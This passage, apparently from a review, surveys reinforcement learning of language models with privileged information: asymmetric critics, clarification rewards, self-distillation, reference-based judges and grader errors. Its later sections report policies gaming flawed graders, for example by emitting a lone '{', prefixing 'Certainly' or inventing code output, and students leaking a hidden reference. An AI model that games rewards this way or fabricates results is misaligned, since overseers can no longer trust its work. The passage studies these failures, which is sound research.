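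The simulated user's answers also introduce luck. One hidden program uses an ancestry threshold of 25% to decide whether a government should recognise a tribe. The untrained model got the figure with its second question. The SWEET-RL model asked about the ancestry ratio repeatedly, but the simulated user replied four times that it was not sure, even though it could see the figure. The model's final program left out the threshold.

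### Exploring unknown functions

*Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (Ashok, Thomason and May, 2026) replaces the user with a piece of software. The agent can run a Python function but cannot read its code, and has to describe what the function does. It starts with two input-output examples. It then repeatedly plans a test, chooses an exact input, sees the output and revises its hypothesis, until it decides to stop. A judge compares the final description with the true one and scores it from 1 to 5.

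Insufficient exploration was the most common failure among the three strongest models tested, accounting for 48.7% of their errors. In one case, the function removed plus signs, but Claude Opus tried several ordinary words, got each one back unchanged, and concluded that the function never changed its input.

To train agents to explore better, Ashok and colleagues use a frozen copy of the agent's base model that can read the true description. They call it a critic and describe this as the first use of an asymmetric actor-critic to train language models by reinforcement learning, although SWEET-RL had appeared 18 months earlier. It is really a judge that sets rewards, since it does not predict the reward still to come. For each planned test, it awards up to 1 for how well the test would distinguish between hypotheses. After each revision, it rates the hypothesis s on a scale from 0 to 1, and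 the agent receives

2 × (s + b)

The term b is +1 if the agent stops with s above 0.7 and −1 if it stops with a lower s. It is also +1 if the agent continues with s below 0.3, and 0 otherwise.

The table gives average description scores for two models, along with the alternatives that Ashok and colleagues tested.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.92 | 1.99 |
| Judge that knows the function, scoring every step | 2.04 | 2.13 |
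| Same rewards, but the judge does not know the function | 1.22 | 1.34 |
| Judge that knows the function, scoring only the final description | 1.86 | 1.91 |
| Imitating a stronger model that explored without the answer | 1.96 | 2.02 |
| Imitating a teacher that knew the function | 1.81 | 1.79 |

The gains are modest for a five-point scale, but they seem to come from exploration, because the trained models were no better than before at guessing the function from the two examples alone. Using a judge without the true description seriously hurt performance. That judge may have accepted wrong hypotheses and so rewarded the agent for stopping early, since language models in this study tended to overrate their hypotheses.

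Imitating the knowing teacher did harm in a different way. The teacher was the base model with the true function in its prompt and an instruction to reason as if it were working the function out. It rarely made more than three queries, because the function in its prompt was enough to pick inputs that would reveal the function's behaviour. The models trained to imitate it made only 0.13 and 0.57 queries on average, compared with 12.5 and 15.3 for those trained with the knowing judge. They learned to act like an informed agent without having its information. Training with the judge avoided this because the agent was trained only on text it had written itself, and the hidden description affected only the rewards.

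The judge's scores rate the current hypothesis and add bonuses rather than estimate the agent's future reward, and the bonuses can reward the agent for staying wrong. An agent that continues with a hypothesis rated 2 out of 9 receives 2.44, but one that improves it to 5 out of 9 and continues receives only 1.11. If the trainer adds up the rewards over an episode, an agent with a completely wrong hypothesis can collect 26 points over 13 rounds, minus 1 for running out of time. An agent that finds the right answer in the first round and stops gets 4, leaving aside the smaller rewards for planning and running tests. This may explain part of the increase in queries, although the better descriptions show that the agents were not merely stalling.

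Scoring only the final description avoids these perverse incentives, but training on that reward did not converge. Flawed feedback at every step can work better than a correct reward that is too sparse to learn from.

### Scoring a question by its reply

Another way to score a question is to measure what the reply adds. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, ask a frozen language model how likely the correct answer is, with and without the user's reply:

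gain = log P(answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(answer | conversation without it)

The trainer needs the hidden answer to look up these probabilities, but the frozen model never receives it as input. In the ask-or-filler example, the reply raises the hidden answer's probability from 0.25 to 1, a gain of log 4 (about 1.39), while filler gains nothing. The score correctly ranks asking above filler because the starting probability comes from a model that hasn't seen the answer.

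It is less clear whose beliefs the trainer should use. IGPO, an earlier method that *A²TGPO* (2026) describes and builds on, uses the policy's own probability of the answer. This score is closer to what the policy can do with the reply, but Li and colleagues object that it drifts as the policy changes. Neither version is a true estimate of future reward, since a reply can make the answer more probable even if the policy doesn't act on the reply.

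Li and colleagues also keep the final reward, and add a bonus or penalty based on a hidden label that marks each request as ambiguous or clear. In a test on financial tables, their 7-billion-parameter model never asked a question before reinforcement learning. Afterwards it asked questions in response to 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones, and its answer score rose from 0.58 to 0.80 out of 1.

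*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each turn without the hidden answer, by measuring how much the reply changes the probability of the agent's next action. This gives credit to what the paper calls "honorable failures", in which the agent asks a good question but then writes a faulty program. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the method solved 43.9% of ColBench's programming tasks, against 36.1% for the best group-relative alternative. The result isn't directly comparable with SWEET-RL's 40.4%, because the base model and simulated user were different and the agent trained on fresh conversations. It does show that a turn score can be useful without privileged information. But a reply can also change the agent's next action for the worse, and without the final reward the success rate fell to 28.5%.

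A question may also get credit for revealing what the agent could have guessed. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) deals with this by comparing several conversations that start from the same request. Details that the agent can guess from the request tend to appear in all of them, so subtracting the group average leaves credit mainly for questions that revealed more.

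All of these scores depend on how the simulated user behaves. In early experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an overly cooperative simulated user revealed the next part of its hidden goal even when the agent only asked whether it had anything to add. The agent soon learned to ask almost only vague questions like this. They did produce information in training, so even a perfect estimate of the policy's future reward with that user would have favoured them. The remedy was to train with a stricter simulated user.

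## A teacher that has seen the answer and scores every token

SWEET-RL scores a turn by the ratio of two probabilities and must train a critic to compute one of them. *On-policy self-distillation* gets a similar ratio without training a critic. The trainer copies the policy, adds privileged information to the copy's prompt, and compares the probabilities that the two models give each token. Papers call the copy the *teacher* and the policy the *student*. Both start as the same model, so the teacher's only advantage is the privileged information.

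### How the teacher scores a response

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced a version called OPSD for mathematics problems that come with a written solution. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The student receives only the problem and writes up to 1,024 tokens of a response.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives the problem, the reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. It writes nothing. It reads the student's response and, at each position, gives a probability to every token that could come next.
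3. The trainer measures the gap between the teacher's probabilities and the student's at each position.
4. The trainer adjusts the student to shrink the gap and leaves the teacher unchanged.

The gap is a KL divergence, which is zero when the two models agree:

KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σᵥ p_T(v) log [ p_T(v) / p_S(v) ]

Here p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues capped each term because the teacher and student often differed more on stylistic words, such as connectives, than on mathematical ones, and the stylistic words would have dominated training.

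A cheaper variant looks only at the token the student wrote and uses the log-probability gap as that token's advantage:

A = log p_T(token) − log p_S(token)

Suppose the teacher in the calendar example reads that the user meant 4 March and gives "4 March" a probability of 0.95 and "3 April" 0.05, while the student gives each 0.5. Writing "4 March" then earns the student log(0.95/0.5) = +0.64, and writing "3 April" earns it log(0.05/0.5) = −2.30. Each token gets its own reward, and no grader checks the finished response. A token in a wrong solution still earns a positive reward if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does.

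*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026), published in the same month, presents a similar method called SDPO. Its teacher reads a successful attempt at the same problem or feedback on the response, such as an error message. In one example, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." When the teacher rereads the function with this feedback, its token probabilities drop at the mistake and barely change elsewhere.

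A baseline could not use this feedback, because the response caused it. In SDPO, however, the teacher's score replaces the reward, so the score itself has to point towards higher reward. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, prove that it does for one ideal teacher:

π*(y) ∝ π(y) exp( R(y)/β )

This teacher, π*, is the current policy π with the probability of each response y adjusted for its reward R(y). If rewards are 0 or 1, every correct response becomes more likely by the same factor, and moving towards π* follows the policy gradient exactly. A model that has read one reference solution may instead favour that solution over other correct ones, and it may also change its writing style.

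Adhinarta and colleagues compared training gradients with the policy gradient on unseen problems. For the Qwen3 models, gradients from OPSD and SDPO were consistently less aligned with the policy gradient than those from group-relative training, and often pointed away from it.

### Fewer tokens for similar accuracy

The method became popular because it needs little generated text. Zhao and colleagues used one response of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while their GRPO runs used eight responses of up to 16,000 tokens each. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on three mathematics competitions.

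| Model | Before training | GRPO, best checkpoint | OPSD, best checkpoint | OPSD, after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 37.7 | 43.4 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 62.7 | 63.6 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 64.0 | 64.8 | 63.4 |

OPSD matched or beat GRPO at every model size when each method is scored at its best checkpoint. But choosing a checkpoint by its test score inflates the result, and after 100 updates OPSD was behind GRPO's best on the two larger models. The training problems were also a poor fit for GRPO. Within 100 updates, more than half of its batches had no differences in reward within any group, so they gave it no training signal. OPSD still gets a signal from such problems, which is a real advantage.

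Papers disagree on whether OPSD saves computation. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, August 2026), a review of the field, reports that one OPSD update takes 20.6 seconds against 11.2 for GRPO on an equal budget, because the teacher has to process the text too. It concludes that generating fewer tokens does not save computation. Measurements of whole training runs contradict this. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that 50 updates of an 8-billion-parameter model took 2.2 GPU-hours with OPSD and 280 with GRPO, because OPSD's responses were much shorter. Accuracy was 60.8% with OPSD and 63.4% with GRPO, both below the 64.1% before training. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, OPSD was slightly more accurate, at 38.0% against 37.1%.

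Hübotter and colleagues reported larger gains for SDPO. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO solved 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and it reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated responses. They also trained on individual problems so hard that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving them in 64 attempts. SDPO found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. Error messages give SDPO guidance before its first success, when a reward of 0 or 1 gives none.

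### The imitation gap

An agent that copies a better-informed expert may not learn to search for what the expert can already see. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*. An agent is in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, but it can see only a short distance. It should walk to one end and turn back if the goal is not there. The expert sees the whole corridor and always walks straight to the goal, so it never demonstrates this search.

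The expert goes left in half of the episodes and right in the other half, and the agent can't see why. The closest imitation is to step left or right at random until an end comes into view. If the corridor has 20 squares on each side and the agent can see one square ahead, this random walk takes 381 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 39 for the simple search.

Weihs and colleagues prove that an agent trained to copy such an expert learns the expert's average behaviour:

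π_copy(a | h) = Σₛ b(s) π_expert(a | s)

They call the difference between the two policies the *imitation gap*. Averaging over the belief gives the correct value of a history, but averaging the best actions for the possible states may give an action that is poor in all of them.

Another of their examples has four doors. One opens with a long code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, in an order that changes every episode. The expert can see the order and always opens the door worth 2. An agent that copies the expert can't see the order, so it opens one of those three doors at random, loses 2/3 on average, and never tries the code. Reinforcement learning afterwards may not fix this, because the agent would have to find the code by chance.

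The calendar example works the same way. If the teacher reads the intended date and is certain of it, the student's best imitation is to answer "4 March" 70% of the time and "3 April" 30% of the time. This scores an average of 0.58, against 0.7 for always answering "4 March". The student also stops writing replies that name both dates, because a teacher that has read the intended date would not write one.

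SDPO's basic loss swaps the two models in the KL divergence, which favours answers to which no teacher assigns a very low probability. If the teacher assigns 95% probability to the date it has read, the best imitation under this loss answers "4 March" 76% of the time and scores 0.61, which is better but still short of 0.7.

### A loss that cannot reach zero

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, worked out in April 2026 what this means for OPSD's loss. They prove that it has two parts:

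loss = KL(averaged teacher ‖ student) + I(token; r | problem, earlier tokens)

The averaged teacher takes the mean of the teacher's probabilities over all the references r that could accompany the problem and the text so far. The student can match this average, so training can reduce the first part to zero. The second part, which the student cannot change, is the *mutual information* between the next token and the reference. It measures how much the teacher's predictions depend on which reference it is given.

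If the student gives each date a probability of 0.5 and the teacher is certain, the loss is 0.69. Of this, 0.08 is reachable and 0.61 is the mutual information. Training removes the 0.08 by raising the student's probability for "4 March" to 0.7, and then the loss stops falling.

The mutual information does not depend on the student, so it does not affect the average gradient, which is the gradient for copying the averaged teacher. But even after the student reaches its target of 70%, an example in which the user meant March pushes "4 March" up with a strength of 0.3, and one in which the user meant April pushes it down with a strength of 0.7. These pushes cancel in a batch of seven March examples and three April ones. Any other mixture moves the student away from its target, and this noise persists however long training lasts.

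Yang and colleagues argue that training therefore has two phases. At first the student is far from the averaged teacher, and the useful part of the gradient dominates. Later the gradient is mostly reference-specific noise, which pushes the student to guess the hidden reference from the problem.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 updates and then declined. Over 100 updates, the model referred more and more often to a reference solution that it had never received. One response included "But wait, the reference solution says 'No', which contradicts my calculation." They call this *privileged information leakage*. The gap between student and teacher fell briefly and then stayed close to its starting value, but it fell steadily when they used a separate, stronger teacher with no hidden information.

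In *MASS*, Liu, Noroozi and Madhow (2026) also saw OPSD peak early and then decline in a 4-billion-parameter text model.

### Noise or a poor target

The decomposition is correct, but it does not establish that noise causes the decline. All policy gradients are noisy, and small steps and large batches usually keep the noise under control. Yang and colleagues reply that random errors may not cancel out in a neural network, because each update changes where the next one starts. This is possible, and comparing batch sizes would test it. They also trained OPSD with a learning rate ten times that of GRPO, following the original settings, and the higher rate would speed up any kind of drift.

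Memorised references can't explain a peak this early. At 256 problems per update, the student had seen about 5,000 of the 123,000 training problems after 20 updates, so it had seen few of them twice.

The averaged teacher may cause some of the leakage. Every teacher prompt contains a reference solution. If this makes the teacher more likely to write "the reference solution says", the averaged teacher is more likely to write it too. The student would then learn the phrase from the reachable part of the loss, even without noise.

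Other papers also question whether the teacher is a good target for the student. *DemoPSD* (2026) argues that even without leakage, a student that copied the teacher exactly would lose its own ability to reason. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites research that attributes OPSD's failures in mathematics to the student learning an average of teachers.

The two explanations need different remedies, because larger batches or several references per problem would reduce noise but would not improve a target that is wrong on average.

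### Lost expressions of uncertainty

The best evidence for a poor target comes from Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 hard mathematics problems with different amounts of help, and counted how many times it used ten words that often express doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check".

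| What the model read besides the problem | Score | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A model with the full solution in its prompt has little to check or reconsider. Without the solution, "wait" often begins the step in which a model notices an error and tries something else. A teacher that has read the solution gives words like "wait" a low probability on almost every problem, whichever solution it has read, so the averaged teacher does too. Like the expert in the corridor, the averaged teacher does not search, and training on more data would only make the student copy that behavior more closely.

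To test whether losing these words matters, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct responses written without help and another on 800 written with the solution in view. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided responses and to 20.2% after training on the aided ones. Every training response was correct, so wrong answers can't explain the difference. The aided responses were also much shorter, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from missing expressions of doubt and how much from missing reasoning.

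On-policy training did similar damage. SDPO with the full solution lowered the model's AIME score by about 40% in relative terms, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. The damage was smaller when the teacher read the solution without its reasoning, and greater when the teacher's weights slowly followed the student's, because a more confident student then produced a more confident teacher.

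In another test, Kim and colleagues trained the model with GRPO but penalised the ten words, even in correct responses. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. Suppressing doubt is therefore enough to cause some of the harm. The smaller drop may mean that the list missed other ways of expressing doubt, or that SDPO also does harm in other ways.

### Familiar problems and new ones

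Hübotter and colleagues also saw responses get shorter, by up to a factor of 11, but accuracy rose in their experiments. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the problems were. The chemistry questions on which SDPO did so well were of only six types, and the test questions were of the same six types. A model that has practised a type of problem many times gains little from expressing doubt at each step.

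They tested this by varying the number of mathematics problems used in training. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, its training score fell behind GRPO's. Even when trained on the full set of 14,000 problems, the SDPO model scored lower on unseen competition problems than it had before training.

SDPO's LiveCodeBench result has a similar weakness, because Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested on the same 131 programming problems and withheld only half of each problem's test cases during training. Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate training and test problems. On the new problems, GRPO raised three models' scores by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 percentage points, while SDPO lowered them by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9. SDPO's gains on the training problems did mostly carry over to withheld test cases,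 so the programs were usually correct rather than just fitted to the visible tests.

SDPO can still be the better choice for a narrow task. In Adhinarta and colleagues' chemistry experiment, it reached 77.7% against GRPO's 68.9%. But on average across biology, materials science, physics and tool use, SDPO lost 16.6 points while GRPO gained 1.6. Such losses don't matter when a model is trained on one hard problem only to solve that problem, because the training doesn't have to carry over to others.

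### What the reference solution contributes

If the teacher helps by passing on what it has read, a relevant solution should work much better than an irrelevant one. Li and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by training five models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with teachers that read the full solution, only the final answer, or the solution to an unrelated problem. The table shows the average change in accuracy on competition problems, in percentage points. The last column shows the gap between teacher and student before training, averaged over ten models.

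| What the teacher read | Change with 256-token responses | Change with 1,024-token responses | Initial gap (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 | 0.108 |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | −0.7 | −1.0 | 0.054 |
| Final answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 | 0.016 |

With longer responses, the relevant solution was no better than the irrelevant one. The correct final answer did the most harm, although it changed the teacher's predictions least.

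This fits poorly with the noise explanation. Mutual information is one part of the gap, so it can't exceed it. For a teacher that reads only the answer, it was therefore at most 0.016 at the start, yet this teacher was the worst of the three. Noise could still contribute, because Li and colleagues used an optimizer that enlarges small gradients. But the amount of hidden information that enters the signal does not predict the damage.

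Even the correctness of the answer made little difference. Li and colleagues gave some teachers wrong answers, changed either by a fixed rule or at random. Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 34.0% to 39.9% with correct whole-number answers, and to 42.2% and 40.8% with the two kinds of wrong answers. OLMo-3-7B-Think's score fell from 63.5% to between 56.9% and 58.9% in all three cases.

Much of OPSD's reported gain seems to come from a difference in writing style between the teacher and the student. Qwen3 models can either reason at length before answering, which is called thinking mode, or answer without doing so. Zhao and colleagues had the student write without thinking and the teacher score in thinking mode, then tested the student in thinking mode. When Li and colleagues did the same with three sizes of Qwen3, average accuracy rose from 53.5% to 56.2%. It still rose to 55.4% when they removed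 the solution from the teacher's prompt. With both models in thinking mode and the solution included, it fell to 50.7%.

Adhinarta and colleagues also concluded that OPSD passes on habits from thinking mode and makes little use of the solution. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) cites two more studies that found gains without a solution to the problem at hand.

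Seeing the solution does help a model when it writes the text itself. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) cut off a 1.7-billion-parameter model's failed responses partway through and had the model finish them. It reached the right answer 37% of the time without help, 32% with an unrelated solution in its prompt, 61% with the final answer, and 77% with the full solution. When the original response had been correct, the model succeeded 95% of the time without help and 99% with the solution.

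The teacher's advantage is thus greatest on failed responses, where it depends on information the student lacks. About 72% of the responses in the OPSD training on this model never reached a correct answer, mostly because they hit the length limit. Most of the training signal therefore came from responses where the student could not reproduce the teacher's advantage.

*DOPD* (2026) directly tested the effect of unequal information, using separate teacher and student models. When only the teacher or only the student had privileged information, performance improved slightly early on, then declined. When both had it, the early advantage disappeared.

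### Letting the reward set the direction

Yang and colleagues' repair, RLSD, brings back the reward. It starts from GRPO's advantage A, which is positive for correct responses and negative for wrong ones. The teacher, which reads only the final answer, then changes how much of it each token receives:

credit = A × [ (1 − λ) + λ · clip(w) ]

For a correct response, w is p_T/p_S, so tokens the hidden answer makes more likely get more of the credit. For a wrong response, w is p_S/p_T, so tokens the hidden answer makes less likely get more of the blame. The clip keeps w between 0.8 and 1.2, and λ falls from 0.5 to 0 over the first 50 of 200 updates. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks that combine images and text.

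| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 51.5% |
| OPSD | 52.5% |
| SDPO | 52.7% |
| GRPO and OPSD losses added together | 52.9% |
| GRPO | 53.9% |
| RLSD | 56.2% |

RLSD avoided OPSD's late decline, as expected, since it is nearly the same as GRPO. The teacher can change a token's credit by at most 10% and has no influence after 50 updates. A gain of 2.3 points over GRPO is surprisingly large for such a small, brief adjustment, so it needs to be replicated. Liu and colleagues also found that RLSD kept improving where OPSD declined, and it scored 65.3% against OPSD's 62.7% on a 4-billion-parameter model. They did not compare against GRPO, so we can't tell from their result how much the teacher added.

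RLSD's teacher can change the sign of a token's average credit, even though it never changes the sign in any single response, which is why Yang and colleagues say RLSD can't leak privileged information. Suppose "wait" appears equally often in correct and wrong responses, with advantages of +1 and −1. GRPO gives it an average credit of zero. If RLSD's teacher assigns "wait" a low probability, then at λ = 0.5 its credit can fall to +0.9 in a correct response and −1.1 in a wrong one, an average of −0.1. RLSD can therefore discourage expressions of doubt too, though far more weakly than OPSD. A critic that sees the same answer but supplies only a baseline does not have this bias.

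Hossain and colleagues kept OPSD's loss but changed the responses it applies to. Their method, OASIS, samples eight responses per problem and trains only on the shortest one with a correct final answer. The teacher reads another attempt, usually a failed one, instead of the reference solution. OASIS improved models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters by 3.2 to 3.8 points, while OPSD's gain fell from 3.05 points on the smallest model to 1.98 on the middle one and 0.14 on the largest. Sampling eight responses offsets part of OPSD's reduction in generated text.

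Liu and colleagues' method, MASS, averages the predictions of several teachers, each reading the reference with different passages hidden. The 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 67.7%, continued to improve over 250 updates, and largely kept the words of doubt. Averaging should reduce reference-specific noise, as Yang and colleagues recommend on theoretical grounds. But hiding passages also gives each teacher less information, which changes the target, so the result fits both explanations of the decline.

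### What the August 2026 review holds settled

Robert and Qader reviewed the work on mathematical reasoning up to August 2026, nearly all of it on models of a few billion parameters. They consider it settled that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it from its own input. They take this criterion from robotics, where a driving agent with only a camera can learn from one that sees a map, because the camera shows most of what is on the map. They also consider it settled that the reference solution is among the worst things to show the teacher.

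Self-distillation can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the variety of its solutions. In one study of an 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the success rate of single attempts from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed fell from 83.6% to 78.5% because the model had lost some of its rarer ways of solving problems.

Researchers disagree about which tokens should count most and when to update the teacher. They also disagree about forgetting: Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO damaged earlier abilities less than GRPO did, while another study found the reverse. Another dispute is over what the teacher should read instead of a solution. Robert and Qader favour hints, plans and corrections of specific errors. In an experiment with a stronger teacher model, the score was 71.3 with step-by-step hints, 63.0 with no privileged information,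 and 59.5 with the final answer. No study has compared all the options in self-distillation under the same conditions.

The September experiments make the reconstruction criterion look less settled than the review suggests. Showing the teacher the solution to an unrelated problem did less harm than showing it the correct answer, even though a student cannot reconstruct the unrelated solution.

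## Judges that compare a response with a reference answer

A self-distillation teacher turns the reference answer into a score for every token. More often, a grader rewards a finished response if it matches the reference. As the calendar example showed, this reward gives a correct gradient on average even when the policy could not infer the answer from its input, as long as the grader judges correctly. Graders make some mistakes, and the damage depends more on which responses they misjudge than on how many.

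### From matching rules to judges

In mathematics, the grader is usually a short program. The policy is prompted to put its final answer in a box, and the program extracts that answer, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the reference. These programs rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject right ones written in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found that they reject 7–14% of correct answers in mathematics on average. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that they reject more than 40% of correct answers on a set of questions with more varied answers.

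Many questions have no simple answer for a program to match. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected school mathematics problems and university exam questions in subjects from medicine to law. Only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the exam questions had a single-term answer that a rule could check. They therefore used a language model as a judge. It reads the question, the reference answer and the last step of the response, then outputs yes or no. The reward is 1 for a yes or, in a softer version, the probability the judge assigns to yes. To save computation, they trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 160,000 verdicts from a 72-billion-parameter one.

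The table gives the percentage of test questions that the trained policies answered correctly.

| Reward | Mathematics, 20,000 training questions | Mathematics, 100,000 | Exam questions, 20,000 | Exam questions, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching rule | 58.2 | 51.7 | 26.2 | 16.9 |
| Small judge | 63.4 | 65.0 | 30.8 | 35.0 |

More data helped the policies trained with the judge and eventually harmed those trained with the rule. The rule was a weak baseline because it rewarded only responses that contained the text of the reference, and the mathematics references averaged 34 to 54 words. The test also favoured the judge, because the 72-billion-parameter model used to train the small judge also graded the test. A policy that had only learned to produce answers that model accepted would have scored well too.

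### Rewards from the likelihood of the reference

Another approach needs no judge. The trainer measures how likely the policy itself is to produce the reference answer. In Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, the policy writes 16 solutions to each question. For the working wₖ in each solution, the trainer computes the probability that the policy would follow it with the answer a, and the probability that it would follow it with the reference a*. The reward for a is

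reward(a) = Σₖ π(a | wₖ) π(a* | wₖ) / Σₖ π(a | wₖ)

The reward for an answer a is the average probability of the reference answer across possible lines of reasoning, with most weight on those likely to lead to a. An answer earns a high reward if the reasoning that leads to it also tends to lead to the reference.

One example is the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with the reference answer "No". Suppose the policy has written two solutions, one sound and one faulty, with the probabilities below.

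| Answer | Probability after sound working | Probability after faulty working | Reward | Exact-match reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 1 |
| "It is not deterministic" | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 |
| "Yes" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 |

The new reward is almost the same for both correct answers, whereas exact matching rejects one of them. Xiao and colleagues prove that both rewards have the same average over the policy's answers, which is 0.275 here.

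The gradients can differ even when the averages are equal. The new reward depends on the policy's own probabilities, but the training algorithm treats it as a fixed number. If every solution led to the same answer probabilities, all answers would earn the same reward and the policy would learn nothing, while exact matching would still favour "No". Wrong answers can also earn substantial rewards. In a counting problem whose correct answer was 14, the answer 13 earned 0.313.

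The method did slightly better than the alternatives. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with it on general questions averaged 48.7% on six benchmarks, compared with 47.7% for training with a judge, 47.6% with rules and 46.5% with exact matching. Averaging the new reward with the rule-based one gave 49.0%. Training took 67 hours, compared with 58 for the judge.

In open-ended writing, there is no single answer whose likelihood is worth measuring. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model before training to pick keywords from good reference responses and to write small programs that check length and formatting. During training, a response is rewarded for containing the keywords in the right order and for passing the checks. On five writing and instruction-following benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 31.1 with this reward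 and 28.3 with a judge that used a checklist. The keywords show whether a response covers the right topics, but not whether its claims about them are true.

### What random grading errors do

Let f be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts, and g the false-negative rate, the share of correct responses that it rejects. If a policy's responses are correct with probability c, its average reward is

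(1 − g)c + f(1 − c) = f + (1 − f − g)c

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect the gradient. If f and g are constant, the errors multiply the true gradient by 1 − f − g. In the calendar example, where the true gradient is 0.4, a grader with f = 0.2 and g = 0.1 reduces it to 0.28. Training still favours the better answer as long as f + g is below 1. At 1, the verdicts carry no information about correctness, and above 1 they push the policy towards wrong answers.

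*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) extends this to group-relative training, where the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by (1 − f − g)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The paper's model of training predicts that constant errors slow learning without changing where it ends, unless f + g exceeds 1, in which case learning reverses. Experiments on Python problems confirmed the reversal.

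Real training runs end before the policy has fully caught up, so errors do lower the final score. In Gupta and Joshi's Python experiments, policies scored 20.8 with accurate rewards. When f + g was 0.7, they scored 16.0 if most errors were false negatives and 14.6 if most were false positives. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports smaller losses on programming tasks. The best test reward during training was 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, 0.869 at 30% and 0.851 at 40%, though most of these figures come from single runs.

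The formula also doesn't guarantee stable training. In results summarised by Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped, although 1 − f − g is still 0.4 at that rate.

### When errors depend on how a response looks

The formula assumes that the grader is equally likely to accept any wrong response. Suppose a judge accepts 5% of ordinary wrong answers, rejects 5% of correct ones, and accepts a lone "{" 60% of the time. On hard problems that the policy solves 17% of the time, an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.17 = 0.20, while "{" earns 0.60. Training therefore favours "{" over an honest attempt. If the policy initially writes "{" once in a thousand responses, the overall false-positive rate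 is still below 5.1%, so measuring that rate before training would barely reveal the problem.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of grading errors by adding deliberate faults to an accurate grader for arithmetic problems. Random errors only delayed learning. When the grader accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with accurate grading. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

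The two words had different effects because the policy responded differently when it used each one. It put "Certainly" at the start of otherwise sound working. To use the word "python", it wrote code that it could not run and then made up the output.

Graders that rejected correct answers did less harm than graders that accepted wrong ones. When the grader rejected everything in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The number of false positives was a poor predictor of harm. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it produced fewer false positives at the start. The one-sided grader seems to have trained the policy to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

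Using an accurate grader on one step in ten largely rescued the runs that had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step.

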